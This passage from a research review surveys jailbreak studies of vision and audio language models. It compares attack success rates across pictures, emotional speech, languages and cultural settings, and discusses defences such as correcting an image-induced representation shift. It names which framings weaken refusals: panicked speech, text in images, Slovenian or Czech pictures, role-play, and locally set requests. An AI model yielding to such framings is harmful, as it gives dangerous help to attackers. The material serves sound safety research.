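| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4% | 0.9% | 6.0% | 2.9% |

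Two further tests on LLaVA-1.5 suggest that the shift helps cause jailbreaks and is not merely correlated with them. Removing half of the shift cut the ASR on HADES to 46.2%, and removing all of it cut the ASR to 12.4%. Removing the full amount along a random direction left the ASR at 84.2%. Adding the shift to requests that the model had refused turned 68% to 80% of them into successful jailbreaks, depending on the amount added. Adding a random direction did so for at most 1.6% of the refused requests.

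Correcting the shift therefore restores much of the lost safety, but some of the restored cases may not be proper refusals. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three automatic judges rated it harmful, and every other answer counted as a refusal, even if it was confused or useless. Widespread confusion is unlikely, because scores on ordinary tasks barely changed. LLaVA-1.5 lost half a point on one of three benchmarks and nothing on the other two, while Qwen3-VL lost 1.5 points on a set of school science questions. These benchmarks don't measure whether the correction makes the models refuse more harmless questions that sound dangerous.

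Results were again more mixed for split requests. On HADES, the correction brought InternVL-Chat down from 67.7% to 3.6%, but LLaVA-1.5 only from 67.0% to 35.3%. LLaVA-1.5 may fail to detect the harm in some of these pictures, in which case there is no suppressed refusal to restore. Both accounts would then be partly right, and how much each explains would depend on the model and on where the attacker puts the harmful content.

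The correction also remained effective against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. On 100 examples, image patches optimised to evade it reached an ASR of at most 14%, compared with 12% for patches made without that knowledge. However, the correction requires access to the model's internals and does not defend against jailbreaks that use only text.

Qwen3-VL hardly needs the correction for openly harmful text, since HADES attacks succeeded only 2.4% of the time without it. But the mirrored writing used by Chen and colleagues succeeded against the same model 90% of the time. Wei, Li and colleagues tested the correction on the Qwen models only with openly harmful text, so it is unknown whether it would help against the attacks that still work on them.

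### Which property of a picture matters?

Pictures used in attacks differ from harmless ones in many ways at once, and the people who devise these attacks have credited different features with their success. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of four features: the number of distinct visual regions, the density of information, whether the picture was photographed or generated, and its relation to the request. They kept the harmful instruction the same throughout and attributed an effect to a feature only when no other measured feature had changed.

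Only the pictures' relation to the request passed this test, and in only one of the five models. The researchers used a grid of twelve tiles, three containing parts of the written request and nine containing pictures. In one version, the pictures were scenes generated to fit the request. In the other, the scenes were swapped between requests, so the pool of pictures stayed the same and only the pairing changed. Swapping reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL from about 23% to 11%. Swapping only between requests in the same category of harm reduced it slightly less, to 14%. None of the other four models showed a statistically reliable change.

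Wei, Li and colleagues found something similar in LLaVA-1.5. They paired the same text with five generated pictures, and the pictures that matched the text more closely produced a larger jailbreak-related shift and a higher attack success rate.

However, the drop in Qwen3-VL has two possible explanations. A matching scene may make the model more willing to answer, or a harmful scene that doesn't match may make it less willing. Some results support the second explanation. In a single run, off-topic harmful scenes gave an ASR of 17% and a refusal rate of 64%, compared with 24% and 44% for ordinary unrelated photographs. A violent picture beside a question about fraud might act as an extra warning.

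The evidence for such a warning effect is thin. In an exploratory analysis, compliance fell by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in how harmful a scene looked. But compliance was higher when the scene came from the same category of harm as the request than when it came from another, though that difference could be due to chance. The comparison with photographs was reversed in Gemma, where the ASR was 60% for off-topic harmful scenes and 41% for photographs. The generated scenes also differ from the photographs in ways other than harmfulness. A fair test would use generated scenes that are harmless and off-topic, but Chen and colleagues did not run one.

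The number of visual regions made no detectable difference. With one, three or nine different pictures around the written request, Gemma's ASR was 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4%. Earlier tests had left the tiles containing the harmful words out of their smaller grids, which made more tiles seem to strengthen the attack. White borders around the pictures, which nobody had set out to test, mattered more. Gemma's ASR was 60% with the borders and 41% when the pictures filled their tiles.

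This makes simple image filters unpromising. A filter based on how well a tile compresses had to flag 67% of harmless tiles to catch 80% of those from attack images. The size of all these effects also depends on which judge scores the answers. The automatic judge agreed with a human on 80% of 250 answers, and results from a second automatic judge differed from the first judge's by up to 18 percentage points. The effect of matching scenes in Qwen3-VL still appeared with the second judge, and the drop was larger, from 32% to 12%.

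### Models built for several modalities

If distance between image and text features causes the problem, training a model on both together might reduce it. Zhang and colleagues compared 18 open models of three kinds. Four added vision to a language model through a projector. Seven were trained jointly on images and text at large scale, but image features still entered only at the start of the network. The other seven used image features throughout the network, either by feeding them into several layers or by having both modalities share the same layers from the beginning.

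The test measured wrong answers, not refusals, on 1,500 questions about charts, documents and pictures. For each model, the researchers took the questions it had answered correctly and counted how many it got wrong after at least one attack on the image. They started with standard attacks and added two designed for newer models. One aims its changes to the image at the first word where a right and a wrong answer differ. The other makes false text look like a natural part of the scene.

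| How image features enter | Failures, standard attacks | Failures, with added attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Through a projector added later | 86.4% | 97.0% |
| At the start only, after joint training | 71.5% | 88.4% |
| Throughout the network | 50.5% | 75.6% |

More deeply fused models did better, but the standard attacks made their advantage look larger than it was. These models could often read a false label pasted over a picture without adopting it as their answer, but false text that blended into the scene fooled them on a further 20.6% of questions.

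Deeper fusion may not be the reason for the improvement, because the deeply fused models are also newer and trained on different data. Within the Qwen family, failures fell from 79.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 73.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 59.5% for Qwen3.5-9B, but the developer changed more than the fusion. Qwen3-VL, which is deeply fused, also had a much lower attack success rate on HADES than its two predecessors, but better safety training could explain that equally well. Its weakness to mirrored writing shows that deep fusion alone does not make a model refuse requests in pictures that it would refuse in text.

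### How speech changes the answer

Reading a harmful request aloud in calm English seems to add little risk. In Qian and Li's *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026), Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 4 of 95 requests, whether they were given as text or as neutral speech. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025) likewise reports average rates of 2.4% for English text and 2.0% for English audio. The rate for German rose from 3.9% as text to 12.3% as audio, but Portuguese stayed at about 6% in both. The suggested cause is safety training with too little audio, but that alone would not explain why the rate didn't rise in English.

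How a request is spoken can matter far more. Qian and Li kept the words fixed and used a speech synthesiser to say them in six ways. Qwen2-Audio gave 4 unsafe answers to neutral speech, 38 to panicked speech, 35 to angry speech, 32 to fast speech and 28 to whispering, all in the same voice. It gave 29 to a commanding tone, which needed a different voice. When emotional words were added but the delivery stayed flat, it gave only 11, so most of the effect came from the sound. Three people also read 20 of the requests in a panicked voice, and 25 of the 60 recordings got unsafe answers, but there were no neutral human recordings for comparison.

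The effect is less certain for GPT-4o. At least one of the six deliveries succeeded for 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%), while neutral speech succeeded about 2.1% of the time. But six independent attempts at 2.1% each would succeed at least once for about 12% of requests, so much of the increase could come from trying six times.

Emotional speech moved Qwen2-Audio's internal representations away from the direction associated with refusal. The average position along that direction fell from +0.42 for neutral speech to −0.31 for panicked speech. This resembles the shift that pictures cause, though Qian and Li treat the finding as exploratory. One possible explanation is that safety training contains little emotional speech. Another is that the model treats distress as a sign of an emergency, which would fit the high success rate for requests about self-harm (10 of 15).

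*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that other features of a voice also affect whether an attack succeeds. Attacks spoken in synthetic non-native accents succeeded more often than those in native accents, and changing the speaker's apparent age or gender also raised success rates. In one of the studies it covers, attacks spoken with moderate emotion succeeded more often than those with other levels of emotion. These findings come from different models and attacks, so they don't show which feature matters most.

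Systems that transcribe speech before processing it lose tone and accent. *AHELM* (2025) compared such systems with models that process sound directly, using spoken jailbreaks devised against GPT-4o. GPT-4o refused 98.9% of them when it worked from transcripts made by Whisper, a speech recogniser, and 99.4% in a version that processed the sound directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53.3% and Qwen2.5-Omni 51.1%. OpenAI may have trained its models against these attacks after they were published, so the gap between developers may be smaller for attacks that are new to all of them.

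## What happens when the language and the form of the input both change?

An attacker can change the language and the form of a request together, for example by writing it in Slovenian and sending a picture of the writing. If the two changes acted separately, adding their effects would give the effect of the combination. An interaction is the amount by which the real result departs from that sum. For attack success rates (ASR), it is

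interaction = (image − text, in the other language) − (image − text, in English)

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) measured a large interaction in GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. They took harmful requests from AttaQ, an English test set, and machine-translated them into six other languages. They gave the model each request both as typed text and as a picture of the text in plain black letters. In English, the ASR was 1% for text and 5% for pictures. In Slovenian, the rates were 2% and 21%, so the interaction was (21 − 2) − (5 − 1) = 15 percentage points.

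The table gives the ASR for typed requests, then for the same requests as pictures.

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% → 5% | 11% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| Spanish | 1% → 10% | 2% → 4% | 1% → 2% |
| French | 1% → 13% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| German | 2% → 19% | 5% → 5% | 4% → 7% |
| Czech | 1% → 15% | 4% → 19% | 2% → 22% |
| Slovenian | 2% → 21% | 5% → 22% | 9% → 29% |
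| Valencian | 1% → 32% | 3% → 6% | 5% → 16% |

GPT-4.1 mini was about equally safe in all seven languages when requests were typed, so testing only typed requests would have missed the differences that appeared with pictures. With pictures, its refusal rate fell much more in Slovenian (from 79% to 54%) than in English (from 87% to 81%). Czech and Slovenian pictures were risky in all three models, while results for other languages varied more. Pictures in Valencian, a variety of Catalan, were the riskiest in GPT-4.1 mini but low-risk in Llama 4 Scout. In Llama 4 Scout, pictures of English text were safer than typed English.

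Combining attack techniques doesn't always make an attack more successful. Derner and Batistič also tested the requests with a well-known jailbreak instruction, always in English. The instruction usually raised the attack success rate (ASR) for typed requests. But when GPT-4.1 mini received the request as a picture, the instruction lowered the ASR in six languages and left it unchanged in Slovenian.

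Each figure averages three samples of 140 requests, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gaps for Czech and Slovenian are too large and consistent for sampling error to explain. The researchers only spot-checked the translations, and the Valencian versions were translated from English to Spanish and then to Valencian. A single model, GPT-4o, judged all the answers. All seven languages use the Latin alphabet, and results for other scripts look very different.

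### Models that seem safe because they do not understand

Malik and colleagues tested 12 languages in at least five scripts, including Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Hindi and Urdu. Two of their three open models, PALO and Parrot, learned most of their languages late in training, from translated examples. The developer of the third, Qwen3-VL, used multilingual data at every stage of training. The researchers used several language models to translate the harmful questions in MM-SafetyBench, and native or proficient speakers chose the final translations.

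In English, Spanish, French and Chinese, PALO and Parrot gave unsafe answers to between 24% and 33% of typed questions. PALO's rate was only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, but it rarely refused questions in these languages. Instead, it described things that were not in the picture, repeated filler text or went off topic. Malik and colleagues had instructed the automatic judge to count gibberish as safe, so these answers lowered the ASR, a clear case of safety-by-failure.

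Qwen3-VL showed the reverse pattern, with an unsafe rate of 3% in English, 13% in Hindi and 16% in Bengali. It was far safer than PALO in English, but in Bengali it gave dangerous help nearly three times as often as PALO did.

Both patterns fit the earlier formula, u × (1 − r), where u is the share of requests a model understands and r is the share of those it refuses. PALO would reach its 6% in Bengali if, for example, it understood 10% of the requests and refused 40% of those. If Qwen3-VL understood every request, its unsafe rates of 3% in English and 16% in Bengali would be the shares it failed to refuse, and mismatched generalisation predicts more such failures in Bengali.

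Malik and colleagues conclude that using multilingual data throughout training produces real safety, while adding languages late produces only the appearance of it. Three models are too few to establish that. Qwen3-VL is also newer than PALO and Parrot, builds on a stronger language model, and may have had more safety training. The typed questions came with a plain black picture, which may have raised PALO's and Parrot's rates on those questions. Both models follow the design of LLaVA, and a blank image weakened the safeguards of LLaVA-1.5.

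The languages differed more when the harmful words were in the picture and the typed question was harmless. With English text in the picture, up to 35% of PALO's replies and up to 39% of Parrot's were unsafe. With Bengali, Hindi or Urdu text, 0% to 4% of PALO's replies were unsafe and it almost never refused, so well over 90% of its replies were neither unsafe nor refusals.

When text was shown in images, Qwen3-VL's unsafe rates ranged from 5% to 16% and its refusal rates from 4% to 21%. Malik and colleagues take the refusals as proof that the model reads the harmful words, understands them and declines. That is probably true of some replies, but even if the highest unsafe and refusal rates occurred together, 63% of replies would be neither unsafe nor refusals. Some of these may be sensible, harmless answers, but others may be misreadings, so part of Qwen3-VL's apparent safety may also come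 from misreading the text.

In another test, Malik and colleagues kept the foreign writing in the picture but typed the harmless question in English. PALO and Parrot then gave more unsafe answers in several languages. The picture had not changed, so the earlier low rates of unsafe answers can't have been due only to poor reading of the script. The models had also failed to understand the question when it was typed in the foreign language.

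### Why pictures help the attacker in some languages and not in others

Derner and Batistič found that pictures make requests in less common languages more dangerous, while PALO was almost immune to pictures of Bengali. A third factor reconciles the two results. Let v be the share of pictured requests that the model reads correctly, and let u now be the share of those that it understands. Then

unsafe rate = v × u × (1 − r)

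Putting a request in a picture can make a model less likely to refuse it, because the model has had less training in refusing requests that arrive as pictures. This helps the attacker, but the model can also be less likely to understand the request, which makes the attack less likely to work. Suppose a model understands 95% of typed Slovenian requests and refuses 97% of those, so that it complies with about 3% of all requests. If the requests are put in pictures, and the model reads 90% of the pictures correctly, still understands 95% of what it reads, and refuses only 75% of what it understands, it complies with about 21%. In a script where it reads only 5% of the pictures correctly, it complies with about 1%, even if the other two rates stay the same.

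A comparison of scripts within the same models supports this account. In *MLingualFC*, Makwana, Mamta and colleagues (2026) found that two models often answered harmful Punjabi requests sent as text but almost never those sent as pictures, whereas they often answered harmful Spanish requests sent as pictures.

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 100,440 picture-and-question pairs in ten languages. In about half of the pairs the harm is mainly in the picture, and in the rest it is mainly in the typed question. The two halves contain different requests, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of form. But within each half the requests are the same in every language, so the languages can be compared.

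Across 11 open models, the average attack success rate (ASR) for harm in the picture was 34.4% in English and Chinese and 31.7% in the other eight languages. For harm in the text, the rate was lower in English and Chinese (44.1%) than in the other eight (47.9%). A second automatic judge gave the same pattern. The differences are small, but most of the other eight languages, such as French, German, Japanese and Spanish, are also well supported. The study includes no language as poorly resourced as Swahili or Yoruba.

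The split is clearer in individual languages. Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 44.4% of English requests and 29.3% of Arabic ones when the harmful content was in the picture. When it was in the text, the figures were 60.5% for English and 68.7% for Arabic. Script is only part of the reason, because Finnish, which uses the Latin alphabet, followed the same pattern (36.1% for pictures and 77.2% for text). Shi and colleagues also found a low average rate in Norwegian, which they attribute to the models' poor understanding of Norwegian instructions, another likely case of safety-by-failure.

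English requests in pictures were among the most dangerous in this test but among the least dangerous in Derner and Batistič's. How often each model refuses in English probably explains much of the difference. GPT-4.1 mini refused 81% of English requests in pictures, so languages in which it refused less often were more dangerous by comparison. Qwen2-VL-7B seems to have refused far less, so an attack's success depended mainly on how well the model understood the request, and it understood English best. The logic jailbreak described earlier reversed the order of languages for much the same reason.

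If this is right, the order should change as a developer improves refusal in English. Shi and colleagues tested three generations of small Qwen models, with these average rates:

| Model | Harm in picture, English and Chinese | Harm in picture, other languages | Harm in text, English and Chinese | Harm in text, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 43.6% | 35.9% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37.8% | 37.4% | 49.7% | 56.6% |
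| Qwen3-VL | 26.4% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 35.7% |

When the harmful content was in the picture, English and Chinese went from clearly riskier than the other languages to slightly safer. Between the first two model generations, the rate in the other languages rose slightly for pictures but fell by nearly 14 points for text. Models getting better at reading pictures could explain this if it offset their getting better at refusing. When the harmful content was in the text, all languages became safer, but English and Chinese improved most, and the gap between them and the other languages grew from 2.5 points to 11.9.

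Not all larger models follow this pattern. In Qwen3-VL-32B and Google's Gemini 3, pictures remained slightly riskier in English and Chinese than in other languages, by 2 to 3 points. When the harm was in the text, Gemini 3's rate was 14.7% in English and Chinese and 28.1% in the other languages. Text safeguards are therefore still weaker outside the best-covered languages, even in a strong commercial model, while the pattern for pictures depends more on the model.

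### Perturbations that carry over between languages

Language matters less when the attacker computes changes to the picture. Malik and colleagues altered 500 photographs from each of two captioning test sets so that PALO or Parrot would describe them wrongly in one language. These changes also caused errors in other languages, and even pictures altered using Bengali captions made the models' English and French captions worse.

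When the researchers scored only English captions, pictures altered using English captions did the most damage, followed by those altered using captions in other languages the models handle well, such as Chinese. Pictures altered using captions in lower-resource languages did less damage. For longer answers, PALO was about equally vulnerable whichever language the attacker used, while Parrot was most vulnerable to attacks computed in English and Chinese.

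A separate experiment used pictures computed to provoke abusive or otherwise harmful text. PALO gave a substantial share of unsafe answers even in Urdu and Bengali, where it had seemed safest. The pictures pushed the model towards insults, which it can produce without understanding the user's request, so poor comprehension no longer protected it. This result is weak evidence about requests for dangerous instructions, which also require the model to have the relevant knowledge in that language. Malik and colleagues made and tested each picture in the same language, so the experiment does not show whether such attacks carry over from one language to another.

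### English and Mexican Spanish in commercial models

English and Spanish share an alphabet, and leading models handle both well, so misunderstandings should matter little when an attacker switches between them. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) compared the two languages in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Mistral's Pixtral Large and Alibaba's Qwen Omni.

The test used 363 harmful scenarios that 26 experienced testers had written in English. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with a picture. Two native speakers translated the scenarios into Mexican Spanish, and a third checked the translations. Nine American raters scored every English answer, and nine Mexican raters scored every Spanish one, on a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). That produced 52,272 ratings of 5,808 answers. Any rating above 1 counted as a successful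 attack, so the attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of ratings above 1.

| Model | English, text | English, with picture | Spanish, text | Spanish, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |
| Average | 28.8% | 26.7% | 23.1% | 22.0% |

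Overall, attacks succeeded more often in English (27.8%) than in Spanish (22.6%), the opposite of the usual finding for plain requests. On average, the effect of adding a picture differed little between the two languages. It lowered the attack success rate by 2.1 points in English and 1.1 in Spanish. Pixtral Large alone accounts for this one-point difference, and the other three models average a slight difference in the opposite direction.

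Ford and colleagues base their main conclusion on types of attack instead. They report that role-play, in which the attacker asks the model to act as a character, was less effective in Spanish (odds ratio 0.45), while harmful pictures with innocent captions were more effective (odds ratio 1.58). They conclude that safeguards against persuasive language and against pictures fail through separate mechanisms.

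The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3. An odds ratio divides one such figure by another. In English, role-play had 3.2 times the odds of the reference attack, which adds noise or distractions to the request. In Spanish, it had 1.46 times the odds. The 0.45 is approximately 1.46 divided by 3.2, so it compares role-play's advantage over the reference attack in the two languages, not role-play in Spanish directly with role-play in English. The reference attack appeared in only 33 of the 363 scenarios, so the estimate depends heavily on the results from a small group of prompts.

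Similarly, the 1.58 compares harmful pictures with text embedded in a picture. The odds of success for harmful pictures were 1.38 times those for embedded text in English and 2.19 times in Spanish, and 1.58 is the ratio of the second figure to the first. Harmful pictures therefore did better relative to embedded text in Spanish, but they may still have succeeded less often than in English. For example, if embedded text succeeded 25% of the time in English and 15% in Spanish, harmful pictures would have succeeded about 31% of the time in English and 28% in Spanish. Such a drop is plausible because attacks with pictures as a whole succeeded less often in Spanish.

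Ford and colleagues argue that models are sensitive to the rhetoric of English jailbreaks because developers train them largely on human ratings of English answers. On this account, the same rhetoric is less effective in Spanish, while pictures remain effective because they depend less on language. But if English-centred safety training has taught a model to recognise role-play attacks in English, those attacks should work better in Spanish. The explanation could still hold if training had instead made models more willing to play characters in English than in Spanish, but the experiment did not test that. The researchers had access only to the models' answers, so they could not examine any internal mechanism.

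A simpler possible explanation is the translation, which stayed close to the English and did not adapt the scenarios to Mexico. A persona or line of persuasion that works on a model in English may therefore sound less natural in Spanish. Ford and colleagues reject this explanation, arguing that a general cultural mismatch would have weakened all attacks equally, including those with harmful pictures. Their argument holds only if harmful pictures became more effective, which the odds ratio doesn't establish. There is also no reason to expect an awkward translation to weaken a photograph as much as a persuasive speech.

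The raters may also explain part of the difference. Different people judged each language, and the lowest rating that counted as a successful attack was "mildly harmful", where opinions vary most. If the Mexican raters were slightly more reluctant than the Americans to call a borderline answer harmful, the ASR would be lower in Spanish even if the models behaved the same in both languages. The two panels were similar in age and gender, and had similar levels of internal agreement, but this doesn't show that they used the same threshold for harm.

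The study's most solid result is the change in the models' ranking between languages. In English, Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model, at 50.5% against Qwen Omni's 31.2%. In Spanish, Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable, at 35.6% against Pixtral Large's 32.0%. A difference in strictness between the panels would not easily explain this, because each panel rated both models without knowing which was which, and a uniformly stricter panel should lower both rates. The reversal also appeared in the full five-point ratings. Most of the reversal came from Pixtral Large doing much better in Spanish. Qwen Omni did only slightly worse, and in the full ratings its change between languages could be due to chance.

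Qwen Omni scored as much safer than the other model in English but slightly less safe in Spanish, so the English scores would have misled anyone choosing between the two for Mexican users. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend that developers have native speakers attack and rate their models in each language before release. All four researchers work for Appen, a company that sells data annotation, and would gain from wider use of such tests. Appen's *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, a web page about the team's earlier English-only study, also promotes human oversight of translation. The researchers have published their ratings and analysis code, so others can check the results.

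Mixing languages can also distort comparisons over time. Ford and colleagues report that the ASR of Mistral's models fell from 62.4% in the earlier study to 41.2% in this one, but the first figure covers only English and the second averages English with Spanish. In English alone, the ASR fell to 50.5%. For OpenAI's models, the reported drop was from 19.2% to 14.7%, but GPT-5's ASR in English was 18.1%, so the English rate barely changed.

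## How do cultural differences shape attacks?

The comparisons so far changed the language or form of a request but mostly kept its content the same. Attackers also differ in what they want and how they ask for it. Researchers often attribute these differences to culture, meaning a group's customs, shared references and ideas of acceptable conduct. The word tends to cover four separate things: the harms people seek; how they frame requests; the scripts, mixed languages and wordplay they use; and where they attack from. These can vary independently. For example, a fraudster in Seoul might want help with a crime that exists only in South Korea, but ask for it in plain English with a jailbreak copied from an American website.

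Most studies compare countries or languages, and neither is a culture. India contains many cultures, and Spanish is the main language of some 20 countries. If a model fails more often on "Korean" prompts than on "American" ones, the cause may be the Korean language, South Korean institutions, or whoever wrote the prompts.

### Harms that exist in one country

Fraudsters in South Korea steal jeonse, the large deposits that many tenants pay their landlords in place of monthly rent. Translating an English test set would never produce a request about this crime. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such local harms in ten countries. Their test has 5,500 cases, with 450 attacks and 100 everyday requests per country.

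The attacks fall into five categories, such as crime and political misinformation. Each category has five topics shared by all the countries, such as online drug trafficking, and five specific to each country. A language model proposed the local topics after searching the web for laws, social problems and documented incidents, and a second model checked them. For each country, two native speakers who had lived there for at least 15 years rated the remaining topics, and the five best-rated in each category went into the test.

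Language models then wrote openly harmful requests on each topic, mentioning local banks, apps or laws, and the native speakers chose three per topic. To turn each request into an attack, one model disguised it, another answered it and a third judged whether the disguise had worked. This process ran against three target models and produced one successful disguise per request for each model. Fifty topics, with three requests each and three disguises per request, gave 450 attacks per country.

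The everyday requests measure cultural awareness. Each one includes, as part of a longer task, a detail that would be offensive or illegal in that country. One Turkish example involves throwing away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. The awareness score is the share of relevant answers in which the model noticed the problem.

The table gives averages over ten leading models. An attack counted as successful even if the answer gave only partial or indirect guidance.

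| Country (language) | Attack success rate | Cultural awareness |
|---|---|---|
| United States (English) | 34.5% | 69.5% |
| Indonesia (Indonesian) | 38.7% | 52.9% |
| Türkiye (Turkish) | 39.1% | 38.5% |
| India (Hindi) | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| France (French) | 43.6% | 46.1% |
| Germany (German) | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| Japan (Japanese) | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Spain (Spanish) | 48.3% | 47.2% |
| South Korea (Korean) | 52.8% | 59.8% |
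| United Arab Emirates (Arabic) | 57.0% | 44.1% |

These averages understate the gaps between countries for most models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 gave unsafe answers to over 90% of attacks overall, so they had little room to do worse in any one country. Without these two models, the average attack success rate (ASR) is 19% for the United States, 41% for South Korea and 50% for the UAE.

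It is much less clear that culture causes the gaps. Choi and colleagues tested one language per country, so they cannot separate any effect of Arabic from any effect of Emirati topics. The models' general skill in each language does not seem to explain the results. On a test of general knowledge, the models scored about the same in Turkish (84.5%) as in Korean (84.4%), but attacks succeeded far less often in Turkish.

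The test may also be harder on other OpenAI and Google models than on other companies' models, because every attack had already succeeded against GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may have contributed to Claude Sonnet 4.5 having the lowest ASR, at 2.8%. The attacks also differ between countries. If the attacking model wrote more persuasive disguises in Arabic than in English, the UAE would look less protected for reasons unrelated to the harms people seek there.

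Within each country, attacks on local topics succeeded barely more often than attacks on shared ones, with an average ASR of 45.3% against 44.2%. Choi and colleagues point out that the requests on shared topics also mentioned local banks and apps, so this comparison probably understates the effect of local content. It does suggest that once a request is set in a country, choosing a harm unique to that country adds little. The better reason to include local topics is coverage, since a developer who never tests for deposit fraud will not find out how a model handles it.

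### Knowing a culture and resisting attacks

Knowing a society well may not help a model resist attacks set there. South Korea had the second-highest cultural awareness score but also the second-highest attack success rate (ASR). Across the ten models, those with more cultural awareness tended to have a lower ASR (a correlation of −0.74), but three open-weight models account for most of that correlation. Among the seven closed models, the correlation was −0.27 and could easily be due to chance.

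Seven models are too few to show that the two abilities are unrelated, since the 95% range for the correlation is about −0.85 to +0.61. The results for individual models are better evidence of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest awareness score, at 76.1%, but gave unsafe answers to 43.4% of attacks. Grok 4.20 gave unsafe answers to fewer attacks, 30.6%, but noticed only 25.4% of the cultural problems.

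Models can also know about a problem but fail to notice it unprompted. When Choi and colleagues asked about the same customs and laws in short, direct queries, the models recognised 83.2% of the problems, compared with 49.9% when the problems were part of a longer task. Grok 4.20's rate fell from 83.9% to 25.4%.

They also tested 27 models built for particular countries or languages. Most scored below 15% on awareness, and the best, South Korea's EXAONE, reached 30%. Training a model on a country's language evidently does not give it much awareness of that country's customs, though many of these models are also small.

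Some of the local models had a low ASR because they did not engage with the request, another case of safety-by-failure. CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, gave unsafe answers to 8.0% of attacks and irrelevant or incoherent ones to 62.9%. Of the seven local models with an ASR below 35%, four gave irrelevant or incoherent answers more often than they refused. India's Sarvam-105B, by contrast, refused 63.7% of attacks and gave irrelevant or incoherent answers to only 1.6%.

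### False news about 34 regions

One way to separate local content from its language is to translate it into English. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *JailNewsBench*, did this with news. They collected real articles from 34 regions in 22 languages and produced about 300,000 instructions for turning them into false ones. They gave these instructions to nine models, with and without jailbreaks. Three of the nine (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4) also scored each false article from 0 to 4 on eight aspects of harmfulness, such as how far the damage could spread.

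The models were safest with American news, and generally safer with news from English-speaking regions than from others. The paper's abstract states the opposite about the United States, but its introduction and results both report lower harm scores there, so the abstract is probably wrong.

Translating the other regions' articles and instructions into English raised or lowered the harm scores by no more than 0.16 points. This suggests that the topics, or what the models know about each region, are more likely than language to explain the gap. The evidence is indirect, because translated news may still read differently from news written in English. Two of the eight scores also depend on how important the story is and how many people it could affect, so a region's result partly reflects which articles were sampled.

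The choice of regions also limits the findings. Kaneko and colleagues left out unstable countries and those with laws against fake news, to make publishing the data less risky. Most of the remaining regions are wealthy. The test therefore provides little evidence about places where a false story might start violence.

The wording of the request made a large difference everywhere. GPT-5 complied with 10.2% of instructions that openly called the task fake news, 51.2% of instructions that described the changes without that label, and 75.3% of those with a jailbreak. Any fluent answer without a refusal counted as compliance.

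### The same requests set in Africa

The clearest evidence about local content comes from *TukaBench*, in which Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the setting of a request and its language separately. Translators put the 100 harmful English requests in JailbreakBench into seven African languages, keeping the Western setting. Two native speakers also adapted the English requests to African settings, with local places and institutions, and translators put these versions into the same seven languages.

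For a third set, people in Nigeria who had not seen JailbreakBench wrote new requests in English about matters such as local government and regional conflict, rather than starting from Western requests. Akinode and colleagues removed the requests that GPT-5.2 trivially refused, which left 343. Native speakers then translated these and changed local details to suit each language.

The table shows average results for nine models, in English and in the six African languages in which all nine were tested (Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba). An off-target answer neither refuses nor gives the harmful help, usually because the model has misunderstood the request.

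| Requests | Unsafe, English | Off-target, English | Unsafe, African languages | Off-target, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western setting | 5.8% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 9.8% |
| Adapted to Africa | 17.0% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Written in Nigeria | 22.5% | 7.7% | 20.0% | 23.0% |

Changing the requests' setting to Africa nearly tripled the rate of unsafe answers even in English, so language could not be the cause. The rate rose in all nine models, for example from 1% to 7% in GPT-5.2 and from 3% to 23% in GPT-4o. Switching from English to African languages raised the rate by 9.5 percentage points for requests with a Western setting, but by only 3.5 points for requests adapted to an African setting. For those written in Nigeria, the rate was slightly lower in the African languages than in English. Studies that only translate Western requests can therefore overstate how much language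 matters and miss the effect of content.

However, that effect may not be cultural. The adapted requests are more detailed than the originals and are not equivalent to them. One original is a request for a guide to cheating in online exams, while its adapted version is a question about what tactics schools in Uganda use to cheat in national exams. A journalist or parent might ask the second question, and a model could reasonably be more likely to answer it. To test the effect of the cultural setting alone, researchers would need equally detailed versions of each request set in, say, a named town in Ohio.

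The Nigerian requests are harder to compare with the others because the filtering removed the easiest ones to refuse. The figures for African languages are also less certain than those for English. The automatic judge agreed with the majority of three native speakers on 65% of sampled answers, from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili.

### Who decides what is harmful?

All these tests rely on someone's judgment of what counts as a local harm. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) recorded that judgment directly. For its Aya red-teaming data, paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino helped build a set of harmful prompts and labelled each one "global" or "local". People everywhere would recognise a global harm, but understanding a local one takes knowledge of a culture or its history.

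The labels help a developer check whether a model handles local harms less well. But they describe only what a prompt is about, not whether people in that country attack in a distinctive way. The two labels are also hard to separate. For example, an insult may depend on a local historical event for its full meaning and still be recognisable as an insult anywhere.

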